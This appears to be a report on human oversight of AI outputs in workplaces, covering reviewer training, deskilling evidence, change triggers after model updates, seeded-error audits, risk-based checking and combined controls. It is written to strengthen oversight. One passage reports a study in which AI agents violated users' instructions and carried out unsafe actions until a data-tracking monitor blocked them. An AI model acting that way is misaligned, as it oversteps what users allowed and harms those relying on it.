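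Training doesn't have to involve this trade-off. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, students who read about the AI's errors did as well as the others on samples where the AI was right. But the task was easy, and people could see the correct answer if they looked. Suspicion is more likely to do harm when reviewers can't easily settle their doubts. A training set should include plenty of correct outputs so that people also practise accepting them.

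### Losing the skill to check

A good reviewer may get worse if she stops doing the underlying work. Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial control rooms, argued that an operator who has to take over from automation "needs to be more rather than less skilled", because something has probably gone wrong. A caseworker who reads AI summaries instead of writing her own may gradually forget what to look for in a tenant's letter.

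The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out suspicious spots. The researchers looked only at 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors did without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of those done in the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4% of those done in the three months after.

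The study didn't assign anyone at random, so the fall may have other causes. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have been falling anyway. The finding still deserves attention because it concerns real patients and a measure linked to their risk of cancer.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such fall in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before the AI and 27.2% after its removal. Three of them improved and three got worse.

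This doesn't refute the Polish result. The plausible range for the experienced doctors in Norway includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in Poland. The studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when their work without it was measured, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary and disappear once the AI has gone, in which case it could still persist where an employer keeps its tool.

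Using the AI didn't clearly teach people anything either. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 31.9% of procedures before they had the AI and 39.5% while using it. Afterwards they found them in 36.3%, but this wasn't a reliable improvement on the original rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Some of these doctors did very few procedures in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest gain.

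Regular practice without AI is the natural remedy. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes it, along with periodic audits of unaided work, but presents both as untested ideas. A hospital could use such audits to monitor a department, but the results for a single doctor would be hard to interpret. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% would require about 820 unaided procedures before and another 820 after, whereas the Norwegian doctors aimed for 100 in each phase.

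In an office, practice could take less extra time because the work can also be used for auditing. Each caseworker could summarise one letter a week before seeing the AI's version, and the auditor could then use that summary as a blind re-review of the AI's.

### Measuring the result and testing for access

Most employers record who has finished the course, as Sullivan & Cromwell did before its faulty motion. Keeping those records probably satisfies the EU requirement to support AI literacy, but an employer that wants to know whether staff check AI output better after the course has to measure how well they check it.

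The simplest way to measure the course's effect is to compare reviewers' miss rate and false correction rate before and after it, using different outputs each time. If ten reviewers each check 20 wrong outputs, their 200 decisions are roughly enough to detect a fall in the miss rate from 40% to 25%, but not from 40% to 35%. Testing again after three months would show whether the effect lasts. Training half of the team first would also provide the untrained comparison group that Qazi and colleagues' trial lacked. Asking people whether they rely too much on AI is a poor substitute for testing them. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, students' self-assessed overreliance had a correlation of only 0.36 with their actual overreliance.

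Requiring people to pass a test before they review makes sense for some work, especially where a missed error could do serious harm and nobody later in the process would notice it. Suppose the test mixes 20 wrong outputs with 20 right ones, and a reviewer has to catch at least 14 of the wrong ones. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors in the long run would pass about 91% of the time, and one who catches half would pass about 6% of the time. Raising the pass mark to 16 would fail more than a third of the reviewers who catch 80%. As with seeded errors, the test also needs a limit on false corrections.

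Long reports are harder to mark than short answers. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), the registry entry for the trial with doctors in Pakistan, describes a scoring guide for detecting whether someone has accepted false information uncritically. An office could do something similar by planting three false claims in a draft and recording whether the reviewer catches each one.

If caseworkers can't use the approved tool until they pass the test, some will probably use a public chatbot in the meantime. It seems better to let everyone use the tool for low-risk work after a short introduction, but let only those who have passed sign off important letters.

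Passing a test shows that a reviewer can find errors when she knows she is being tested and, usually, has enough time. Only errors planted in her ordinary queue can show whether she also finds them in daily work. If she passes the test but keeps missing the same kinds of error at work, another course is unlikely to help, and her manager should first look at how much time she has for each check.

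## Which changes should set off new testing or training?

A reviewer who passes a test in March has shown that she can find the errors the tool was making then, at the pace her manager had set. By September, the supplier may have replaced the model, a colleague may have reworded the prompt, the office may have started using the tool for a second kind of letter, and the one person who knew the tool's oddities may have left. The approval is still on file and everyone still checks the same way, but nobody knows whether those checks still work.

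Change triggers are events that the organisation has decided in advance will set off new testing or training, so nobody has to argue for a new test each time something changes.

### When a better tool makes the results worse

People who use a tool for a while learn where it fails and check those places more carefully. An update can make that knowledge wrong. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this with people who inspected products in a simulated factory and could follow an AI's advice. When an update made the advice more accurate overall but introduced errors in new places, the people and the AI together did worse than before.

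A housing office could have the same problem. Suppose its tool summarises 1,000 letters a week, 200 handwritten and 800 typed, and gets 50 wrong, all of them handwritten. Reviewers have noticed this, so they check handwritten letters properly and catch 80% of the errors, but they skim typed letters and would catch only 20% of any errors there. Then the supplier releases a version that gets only 30 letters wrong, 10 handwritten and 20 typed.

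| | Old version | New version, old habits | New version, after reviewers learn its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong summaries a week | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Errors let through | 10 | 18 | 6 |

The new version makes 40% fewer errors, but 80% more errors reach the tenants' files. The last column is based on the assumption that the new errors have a pattern reviewers can learn to look for, such as all occurring in letters that mention two dates. If the errors were scattered at random among the typed letters, reviewers would have to check all 800 properly to catch 80% of them. At 6 minutes each, that would take 80 hours a week, so a more accurate tool could need much more checking.

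Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update fits what users have learned by its compatibility:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

In this example, the score is 930/950, or 97.9%, which is high even though the remaining 20 cases are the typed letters that cause the problem. A list of the new errors is therefore more useful to a reviewer than a single score.

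On three high-stakes classification tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. They proposed penalising a new model more heavily for mistakes the old one didn't make. Developers can choose the size of the penalty, but they usually have to give up some accuracy to get more compatibility. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tried to improve that trade-off by fitting the update to each user, since users have seen different errors. In one set of results, the average improvement was 12.7%, but it varied widely between users, and three of the eight variants made the trade-off slightly worse on average.

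These methods are for people who train models. An office that rents a language model can't change how the supplier trains it, but it can decide when to switch and what to tell reviewers beforehand. No published tests seem to measure how an update to a language model affects the errors its reviewers catch. The factory experiment shows that the problem can occur, but not how large it would be for someone checking summaries.

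### What each change calls for

The response to a change should depend on what could have gone wrong. The least disruptive response is to note the change in the record. The next is to rerun a fixed test set, a collection of real inputs, such as 200 letters, for which somebody has already worked out the right answers. Retraining reviewers is more disruptive because it takes them away from their work, and suspending the tool is the most disruptive.

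| Trigger | First response | If that finds a problem |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Run the fixed test set before switching and list the new errors | Hold a short session on the new errors, or delay the switch |
| Edited prompt or template | Note a purely visual change; run the test set for any other | Restore the old wording |
| New document type or user group | Add examples to the test set and brief the new users | Limit the tool to documents it handles well |
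| Supplier's unannounced update | Run the test set and re-check outputs since the last good run | Suspend the uses that now fail |
| Incident | Suspend that use if it could cause serious harm again, and look for similar errors | Fix the cause and test again before restarting |
| Audit miss rate above its limit | Repeat the test with new seeded errors | Look at time and screens, then retrain |
| Sudden rise in acceptance rate | Read the usage log and re-check a sample | Test reviewers with seeded errors |
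| Jump in volume per reviewer | Compare the hours needed with the hours available | Add hours or stop using the tool for some work |

When the office runs the test set on a new version, the total number of errors can fall even though the new version gets some letters wrong that the old one got right. In the example, 200 randomly chosen letters would contain about 10 errors with the old version and 6 with the new one, but about four of those 6 would be new errors, all in typed letters. Someone has to pick out the letters with new errors and show them to reviewers. Since a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, it's worth running each letter several times.

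Small edits to a prompt can matter more than they seem to. If a caseworker changes "any deadline" to "the deadline", the tool may start inventing deadlines for letters that have none. The caseworker will probably consider the edit trivial, so the office shouldn't leave her to decide alone whether to test it.

A sudden rise in the acceptance rate may only mean that the tool has improved, in which case retraining everyone would be a waste. A jump in volume is easier to interpret, but training won't help there either, because it doesn't give reviewers more time.

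Suspending the tool works only if someone has the authority to order it and staff have another way to do the work. If the office turns off the summariser without giving caseworkers time to read the letters themselves, some will use a public chatbot. The office should decide beforehand who can suspend the tool and which work can wait.

### Changes that nobody announces

A supplier that runs a model on its own computers can change it without telling customers. Moghaddam and Alipour give this as one reason to tie new testing to events instead of a fixed interval. Their guideline for literature reviews requires a team to retest when the model, its settings or the prompt changes, or when the material changes substantially, for example when the team adds a database. It also requires retesting when the tool misses papers the team knows are relevant, its outputs become unstable, or people override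 it more often.

But an event can't set off a test if nobody notices it. Detecting a silent update takes repeated checks, and the simplest way is to run the fixed test set on a schedule. Moghaddam and Alipour partly accept this. They recommend running a small benchmark at every scheduled update of a review that is kept current, but say that fixed intervals may only supplement the triggers, never replace them.

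A small benchmark may miss new failures. Suppose an update makes the tool fail on 2% of the letters it used to get right. A set of 20 such letters would contain at least one new failure only 33% of the time (1 − 0.98^20), while a set of 200 would contain one 98% of the time. If the software can compare the tool's deadlines with the right ones automatically, running 200 letters every week takes little more work than running 20. If a person has to read every summary, the office may only have time for 20 a week and 200 a quarter.

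Scheduled tests also help when many small changes add up. Ten minor edits to a prompt over a year could each look harmless, and without a scheduled test, nobody would compare the tenth version with the first.

### Medical devices and medicines factories

In the United States, a company that sells an AI medical device used to have to go back to the FDA for each significant change to its software. Since the end of 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has also let companies submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes their intended changes in advance. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

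FDA guidance recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes each change, such as retraining a model on scans from a new type of machine. The second sets out how the company will develop, test and introduce the change, including the results the change must achieve in testing. The third assesses the benefits and risks. If a change falls outside the plan or fails its tests, the company can't use the plan to release it.

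An office could borrow this idea by agreeing that anyone may change the layout of a summary, or add a type of letter, as long as the new version passes a specified test. This saves time on routine changes, so staff only need to debate unusual ones. However, the FDA's plans mostly concern the device. A radiologist who has learned the old version's weaknesses may still need to learn the new one's, and her hospital has to arrange that itself.

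European regulators have drafted a different approach for medicine manufacturers. The draft *Annex 22* from PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, would require a manufacturer to document any change to an AI model, the system around it or the process it serves, and to assess whether the model needs retesting. This includes physical changes to what the model examines, such as a new tablet shape. The manufacturer would have to justify any decision not to retest.

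The draft would require anyone who wants to skip a new test to explain why, whereas in most offices the person who wants to run the test has to justify the time. The draft's rule is worth copying even for ordinary work. The explanation takes only a sentence when a change really is harmless, and it leaves a record of who decided and why if that judgment turns out to be wrong.

The draft also covers companies that test a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision. They would have to monitor that person's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process" and, depending on the risk, might also have to check every output.

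Another of its rules keeps the people who develop a model away from the test data. Someone who can see the 200 test letters can adjust a prompt until it passes on them, without making it any better at handling new letters. Where a small organisation can't fully separate development from testing, PIC/S would let a person who may have seen the test data work on the model only together with a colleague who hasn't.

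Annex 22 was not final in June 2026. Inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with PIC/S, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, which has closed. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) set a target of sending the Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, list early 2027 as the planned publication date.

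The final version may differ a good deal from the 2025 draft on language models. The draft says that companies shouldn't use them in critical applications, where an error could directly affect patients, product quality or data integrity. One reason is that they may answer identical inputs differently. For less critical work, qualified staff would be responsible for making sure the outputs are suitable, and the rules on changes would be optional.

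But the consultation suggested support for allowing such models, and EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) describes a workshop on 30 June and 1 July about how to do so safely. EMA asked the invited experts questions that anyone renting a language model also needs answered: how safeguards can stay effective when the underlying model changes, and how a manufacturer can track a cloud supplier's changes.

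### A measured limit for hospital records

Waiting for a known change leaves out the case where performance gets worse and nobody knows why. Smith and Judeh, whose proposed audit of hospital records sorts statements into supported, unsupported and indeterminate, would also act on a measured error rate:

unsupported-statement rate = unsupported / (supported + unsupported)

If the rate exceeds the hospital's preset limit or keeps rising from its tested baseline, the hospital escalates the problem. It then reviews the tool's settings, narrows what the tool may do, or pauses it. Smith and Judeh would have suppliers announce new versions, and have the hospital set the limits and decide whether to pause the tool.

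This trigger could be weakened by leaving indeterminate statements out of the rate. Suppose an auditor reads 200 statements and finds 170 supported, 6 unsupported and 24 indeterminate. The unsupported rate is 6/176, or 3.4%, but if all the indeterminate statements were unsupported, it would be 30/200, or 15%. An update that made the tool vaguer could lower the measured rate, because statements that used to be clearly wrong would become impossible to judge. A hospital could guard against this by setting a separate limit on the share of indeterminate statements.

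The rate doesn't cover omissions either, so Smith and Judeh suggest measuring those separately. They also propose testing reviewers periodically without AI and responding to a sustained decline with training, a redesign of the work or less automation. Their scheme is untested and gives no figure for the limit, which is the hardest part to choose.

### Choosing the limit

Suppose the housing office seeds 30 errors a month. Reviewers normally miss 20% of errors, or 6 of the 30 on average, and the office wants to know if the miss rate rises to 40%, or 12 of the 30. With 50 wrong summaries a week, that rise would let 10 more through. By chance, reviewers will sometimes miss more than 6 seeded errors when the true rate is 20% and fewer than 12 when it is 40%, so any limit the office sets will sometimes raise a false alarm or miss a real rise.

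| Alarm if reviewers miss | False alarm in a good month | No alarm in a bad month | Average false alarms in 12 good months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 24% | 4% | 2.9 |
| 10 or more | 6% | 18% | 0.7 |
| 12 or more | 1% | 43% | 0.1 |

If a manager considered a 40% miss rate unacceptable and set the limit at 12 misses, the office would overlook 43% of bad months, because reviewers with a true miss rate of 40% will often miss 11 or fewer. With a limit of 8, it would overlook very few bad months but have about three false alarms a year. If each alarm meant a training day for the whole team, people would soon ignore the alarms or argue for a higher limit.

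The office can reduce both problems by running a second test before it acts. Suppose that 8 or more misses lead only to a second set of 30 new seeded errors, and the office acts if reviewers miss 8 or more again. In a good month, this happens about 6% of the time (0.24 × 0.24), the same false-alarm rate as a single test with a limit of 10. In a bad month, the office fails to act about 9% of the time, compared with 18% for the single test. The office needs the second set in only about one good month in four. Reviewers shouldn't hear the first result until the second test is over, since knowing it would probably make them check more carefully for a while.

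The more measures an office uses as triggers, the more often it will get false alarms. If it watched five unrelated measures, each with a 6% chance of a false alarm a month, at least one would go off in about 27% of months when nothing was wrong (1 − 0.94^5). Two or three measures that somebody always follows up are probably better than a dashboard of twenty.

The best limit depends on the harm an error can do. For letters that end a tenancy, three unnecessary investigations a year are worth accepting to find a problem a month earlier. For summaries of feedback on a training course, a limit of 12 might be sensible. The office should choose the limit before it sees the results, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose one that the latest result just passes.

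### Staying on an old version

Some suppliers let customers pin a version, which means they keep using one dated release of a model while newer ones come out. Pinning gives the organisation time to test an update before anyone relies on it. It also makes the miss rate easier to interpret, because the tool's errors are less likely to have changed since the last test.

The drawback of pinning is that the organisation goes without the new version's improvements. In the example of the handwritten letters, 10 errors get through each week with the old version. With the new one, 18 would get through under the old checking habits and 6 after reviewers have learned its errors. If testing and retraining take four weeks, 40 errors get through with pinning, compared with 72 if the organisation switches immediately. After that, staying on the old version lets through 4 more errors a week than switching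 would, or about 200 over a year. A pin that nobody reviews can therefore do more harm than an immediate update.

This calculation assumes that reviewers don't learn to spot the new errors without help. If they learned within a week, switching immediately would let through 36 errors over the four weeks, slightly better than waiting. Learning that quickly seems unlikely in most offices, because reviewers rarely find out which of their approvals were wrong.

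Sometimes the best choice is to use both versions. The old one made no errors in typed letters, and the new one makes only 10 in handwritten ones. If the office sent each kind of letter to the version that handles it better, only about 2 errors a week would get through, with reviewers working as they do now. But the office would have to maintain and test two versions, and few small teams would have time for that.

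Pinning also gives only partial protection, because the prompt, the documents the tool searches and the software around it can change while the model stays the same. An old version may lack security fixes. Many ready-made office tools don't offer pinning, and suppliers eventually withdraw old versions, so the organisation will have to switch at some point. The notice period in the contract should be at least as long as the organisation needs to test a replacement and retrain its reviewers.

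## What do the controls cost, and how can they be combined?

Testing a new model version and retraining reviewers takes hours that the organisation also needs for checking, and checking already uses up part of the time that AI saves. Suppose that each of the 1,000 outputs in the worked example would take 15 minutes to write by hand and takes one minute to produce with AI. The tool then saves about 233 hours a week before checking, and checking every output uses 100 of those hours. An organisation that can't spare the 100 hours will leave some outputs unchecked, either by choosing which ones or by letting reviewers skip whatever they don't get to.

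### When output grows faster than review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double each engineer's merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product. By April 2026, the number of pull requests opened per active developer was 2.09 times what it had been in early 2025. The total number grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

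The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The number with a written human comment still grew by roughly two-thirds, but human review didn't keep up because the number of pull requests had tripled. Automated review filled much of the gap, rising from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

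These figures don't show how many checks people bypassed. The company had begun to let automated review approve some changes, so a missing human review could be within the rules. A reviewer may also have read a change carefully and approved it without commenting.

The quality figures also don't show that the lost reviews were unnecessary. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, but lenient reviewers would keep that figure high. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Reverts are better evidence because they come after the review, but many defects never lead to a revert. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but they don't rule out slower damage.

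In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They found that adopting AI tools, up to and including autonomous agents, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. They attribute the gap to stages that still depend on people, such as review.

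That is plausible, but counts of commits and releases can't show whether anyone checked the code. A release may be late because a reviewer is reading it closely or because it is unread in a queue. One release can also contain any number of commits, so releases might lag behind commits even if reviewers had unlimited time.

Evidence from other projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0% of merged open-source pull requests written by a person with AI got no review or comment from anyone else, though some of those projects may have had nobody else to ask. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers left fewer comments per line of code over time, but this could be because AI writes longer code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five coding agents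 it studied drew more comments, on average, than those written by people. Heavy use of AI therefore doesn't have to reduce discussion, although a doubled workload makes that likely.

### Choosing what to leave unchecked

He and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance which changes people may approve without a human review. Suppose the office in the worked example can pick out the 300 riskiest of its 1,000 outputs, and these contain 35 of the 50 errors. Reviewers check all 300, plus a random fifth (140) of the other 700. They catch 80% of the 35 errors, or 28, and 80% of the 3 errors that the random fifth contains on average.

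| | Hours of checking | Errors caught | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers check everything | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Reviewers skip 40% of checks | 60 | 24 | 26 |
| Office sorts by risk | 44 | about 30 | about 20 |
| Office sorts by risk, but the ranking is worthless | 44 | about 18 | about 32 |

Sorting by risk takes 16 fewer hours than the week of skipped checks and catches about 6 more errors. It still lets through about twice as many errors as full checking, so it is a poor choice where a single error could do serious harm.

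The last row shows what happens if the "riskiest" 300 outputs are no riskier than the rest and contain only 15 errors. Reviewers then catch no more errors than they would by checking 440 outputs at random, and fewer than in the week when they skipped 40% of checks. The office might not notice, because everyone would believe the riskiest outputs had been checked.

The office therefore has to audit the ranking itself, which is the main reason to check the random fifth. Over four weeks, reviewers would find about 10 errors there if the ranking is good and about 22 if it is worthless. The 14 hours spent on this check catch few errors, at nearly six hours each, compared with about one hour each among the riskiest 300. The software should mix both groups in one queue without labels, because reviewers who know that an output is in the low-risk group will probably look less carefully and find fewer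 errors, which would make the ranking seem better than it is.

A ranking can be simple. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes a US state that planned to re-check food-benefit cases before paying them. The state projected that three simple rules for choosing which cases to re-check would cut its payment error rate by about 25%. An office could start with equally simple rules, such as checking every handwritten letter and every letter that ends a tenancy.

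The chance of an error shouldn't be the only thing that decides the order. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose this score:

review value = chance of error × ease of repair × harm / cost of review

One test used 720 answers, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. Whether answers were ranked by risk alone or by review value, nearly all of the 144 selected were wrong. But only about 43 of those chosen by risk could be corrected directly from the evidence, compared with about 102 of those chosen by review value.

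The test involved no human reviewers. Despite the gain, ranking by review value left more of the severe errors unreviewed, and in one detailed breakdown it missed every answer that overstated how far the evidence applied. Such errors score low because they are hard to repair. An office that can hold back a wrong letter doesn't need the error to be easy to repair, so in most cases I'd drop ease of repair from the score and keep the other three terms. It makes more sense to check a tenancy letter with a 2% chance of a £5,000 error before a routine letter with a 10% chance of a £50 error.

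### Making each check cheaper

An organisation can also reduce the work in each check. Jarmak recommends sending each kind of error to the simplest mechanism that can detect it. Software can check whether a cited case exists, compare a quotation with its source word for word, and add up a column of figures. The case lookup should use the court's database, not another language model. A word-for-word comparison would probably have caught Sullivan & Cromwell's misquotations of the Bankruptcy Code, but a lawyer still has to judge whether a real case supports the firm's argument.

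Suppose such checks catch 19 of the 50 errors in the worked example, and reviewers now need 4 minutes for each output because they no longer check dates and totals. Reviewing every output then takes 67 hours instead of 100. If reviewers still catch 80% of the other 31 errors, they and the checks together catch about 44, up from 40.

However, the software would remove the easy errors and leave reviewers with the hard ones. If they caught fewer than about 68% of those, the total would fall below 40. That could easily happen, since people in Beck and colleagues' experiment missed most of the harder mistakes.

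Some rules are easier for software to apply than for people. Hossain and colleagues also tested a monitor that tracks which data went into each file an AI agent creates. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations of the user's instructions. When the monitor could block actions, the rate at which one agent carried out unsafe actions fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The monitor works because it has a complete record of where the data came from, while a person looking at a file name does not.

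Software that can't settle a question may still help reviewers find errors. Chohlas-Wood simulated this for food-benefit payments in the United States, where states will have to pay part of the cost if their error rate is 6% or more. In one method, reviewers searched cases ranked by risk. Another added AI flags for specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a pay stub. In the 25 states where both methods could bring the error rate below 6%, searching without flags typically cost about seven times as much as searching with them.

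The size of that advantage depends on the simulation's assumptions. Reviewers are assumed to take 5 minutes to check a flag and to correct 80% of the real errors they look at this way. Searching one part of a case takes them 10 minutes and gives them a 50% chance of correcting the errors there. When Chohlas-Wood varied these numbers, the method with flags remained cheaper in most states, but it is still unknown whether AI can flag errors this reliably. Flags also narrow the search, because the simulated reviewers looked only at the flag when a case had one. Income that an applicant never reported would leave nothing in the documents to flag.

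Automatic checks may help reviewers less than expected. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, cite a controlled study in which expert developers who read AI-written code reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. An automatic check probably helps most when it settles a question the reviewer would otherwise have to answer herself, and least when it gives her more text to read.

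Links to the source can save reviewers time while leaving the decisions to them. Placing the relevant passage beside each claim was the most promising forced step. If it cut each check from 6 minutes to 3, full checking would take 50 hours instead of 100.

The organisation can also produce fewer outputs to check. If reviewers have time for only 600 of the 1,000 outputs, a manager could ask whether anyone reads the other 400, or whether a caseworker could read the original letters herself in the time it takes to check a summary. Producing fewer summaries gives up some of the tool's apparent benefit, but the unneeded ones weren't saving any time.

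### When is a human check worth dropping?

Some human checks cost more than they are worth. In the worked example, each error caught takes two and a half hours of checking, which costs £75 at £30 an hour. When only 0.2% of outputs are wrong, each error caught takes 62.5 hours and costs £1,875. If a typical error in a summary of course feedback costs £50 to put right, the check loses money in both cases.

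A check can also make the work worse. Suppose 2 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and reviewers mistakenly change 1% of the right ones. They would catch one or two errors and make about 10 false corrections. Openly dropping the check would then be better than keeping a sign-off that reassures people without improving the work.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that scores the risk of each code change, runs automatic checks, and lets qualifying changes through without waiting for a human reviewer. More than 331,000 changes have gone into Meta's code this way. They were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often.

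AI reviewers are also improving quickly. In Yang and colleagues' tests on open-source code, the best one found 71.9% of known bugs, up from 47.7% for the best model five months earlier. The best reviewer also found 64.2% of the bugs that got past the original review and that people discovered only after merging the code.

But Meta's comparison can't show that human review adds nothing. RADAR selects changes that look safe, so they should cause fewer problems than the rest whoever reviews them. A fairer test would send a random share of the qualifying changes to human reviewers and compare the results. The best AI reviewer in Yang and colleagues' study also missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging. AI reviewers did up to 25.5% worse on a company's private code, partly because finding the bugs there more often required knowledge of the wider project.

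The average cost of past errors can mislead when a few rare errors are very expensive. If 99% of errors cost £50 but 1% cost £50,000, the average is about £550, and paying £75 to catch one is worthwhile. But an organisation that has seen only a few dozen errors may not have seen an expensive one yet, so its average may be too low. And where the law requires a person to judge each case, as Arizona's does for some health insurance refusals, cost alone can't decide whether to keep the check.

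Dropping the check seems right when the organisation has measured a low error rate, mistakes are easy to undo, and no law requires a review. The organisation should still check a random sample, or it will lose the evidence that justified the decision. Meta's precautions are worth copying, even though its results are weaker evidence than they seem. For one large group of AI-written changes, Meta lets changes skip human review only after the set of AI instructions that produces them has gone 60 days without causing a production incident. Meta also limits how many such changes can go through each day, and it can pause the automation after an incident.

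### What each control adds

Quicker and easier checks are less tempting to bypass, but some people will still bypass them. The six controls address different kinds of bypass, and each has gaps that another control has to cover.

| Control | Bypass it addresses | Main cost | How people get round it | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules and sign-offs | Skipped checks and unapproved uses that result from confusion | Time to write and update them | Signing without looking | Audits that test whether signers check |
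| Usage logs | Skipped or implausibly fast checks in approved tools | Time to read them, and some loss of privacy | Leaving outputs open, or opening a source without reading it | Rules that define a proper check |
| Forced steps | Use of an output before review | Seconds or minutes on every output, and delays to urgent work | Typing nonsense, or moving to another tool | An exception route, and audits that test the step |
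| Audits | Rubber-stamping, and relying on a second AI tool that misses errors | Expert time, and work on realistic seeded errors | Recognising the tests and warning colleagues | A complete queue, and logs that help explain bad results |
| Role-based training | Poor checks and misuse that result from ignorance | Staff time, repeated as the tool changes | Clicking through the course | Enough time to check, and audits that measure the effect |
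| Change triggers | Unapproved new uses, and old checks that no longer fit the tool | A test set, and time to rerun it | Calling a change trivial | Logs and audits that supply the measurements |

Audits appear most often in the last column because they measure whether reviewers find errors. An organisation that can add only one control to its written rules should probably choose audits. Even together, the six controls can't reliably stop someone from using a chatbot on her own phone. A good approved tool with a short check gives her less reason to do so.

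Small delays add up when they apply to every output. A forced step that takes 30 seconds adds more than 8 hours a week if there are 1,000 outputs, whereas 30 seeded errors take reviewers at most 3 hours. If audits show that the forced step doesn't improve the catch rate, the organisation should remove it.

### Two combinations

A small office and a regulated company need different combinations of controls, partly because the company has to prove afterwards what it did. The table gives a sensible order for each, though nobody seems to have tested either combination as a whole.

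| Order | Ten-person housing office | Regulated insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write one page on the approved tool, its uses, what reviewers compare with what, and exceptions | List the decisions that a person must review by law, and work out the hours they need |
| 2 | Fully check 200 random outputs to learn how often and how the tool goes wrong | Set up individual accounts, logs and a fixed test set before live use |
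| 3 | Put source passages beside claims and automate simple checks | Block the use of outputs until the automatic checks and required reviews are complete, with an exception route |
| 4 | Check the riskiest outputs and a random fifth of the rest | Train reviewers, and let only those who pass a test sign off |
| 5 | Plant two or three errors a week and hold short sessions on the ones reviewers miss | Start with one type of claim, and have independent auditors use seeded errors and blind re-review |
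| 6 | Retest when the model, prompt or type of letter changes | Add types of claim one at a time, with a named person who can suspend each |

The office samples outputs before it ranks them because it doesn't yet know which are risky. The 200 checks are a one-time task of 20 hours and should turn up about 8 errors, enough for a rough first ranking and a short training session. Detailed records of each person's working day would be hard to justify in such a small team.

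After that, the office spends 44 hours a week on checking. Re-checking 25 accepted outputs takes another 2.5 hours, and seeded errors, tests and upkeep might take 3 or 4 more. The total is about 50 hours, which leaves roughly 183 of the 233 hours the tool saved, compared with 133 after full checking. The tradeoff is that about 10 more errors will get through each week. If step 3 makes checks shorter, the office should use some of the time saved to check more of the low-risk outputs.

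The insurer has less freedom to sort by risk. If the law requires a doctor to review every refusal, the insurer can use a ranking to choose which ones the doctor reads first, but not to skip any. If reviewing 1,000 refusals a week takes 100 hours and the doctors have only 60, the insurer has to hire more doctors or refuse fewer claims. It should do this calculation before buying the tool, because logs and forced steps can't make up for the missing 40 hours.

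Zafin, which sells software to banks, has combined several of these controls for its own AI coding agents. Daya, Dunlap and colleagues (2026) explain in *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* that each agent has its own identity in the staff directory and only the access it needs. People can approve the work when a task arrives, when the agent has a plan, and when it has a result. The system records each step, and scheduled tests rerun fixed tasks to detect changes in performance.

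They report that effort fell by 38% on one product and 76% on another, across 49 pieces of work. But Zafin's staff estimated how long the work would have taken without AI, and the company was assessing its own platform. The figures suggest that controls like these needn't use up all the time AI saves. They don't measure how many errors people miss at the three gates, which Zafin could test by planting errors at each one.
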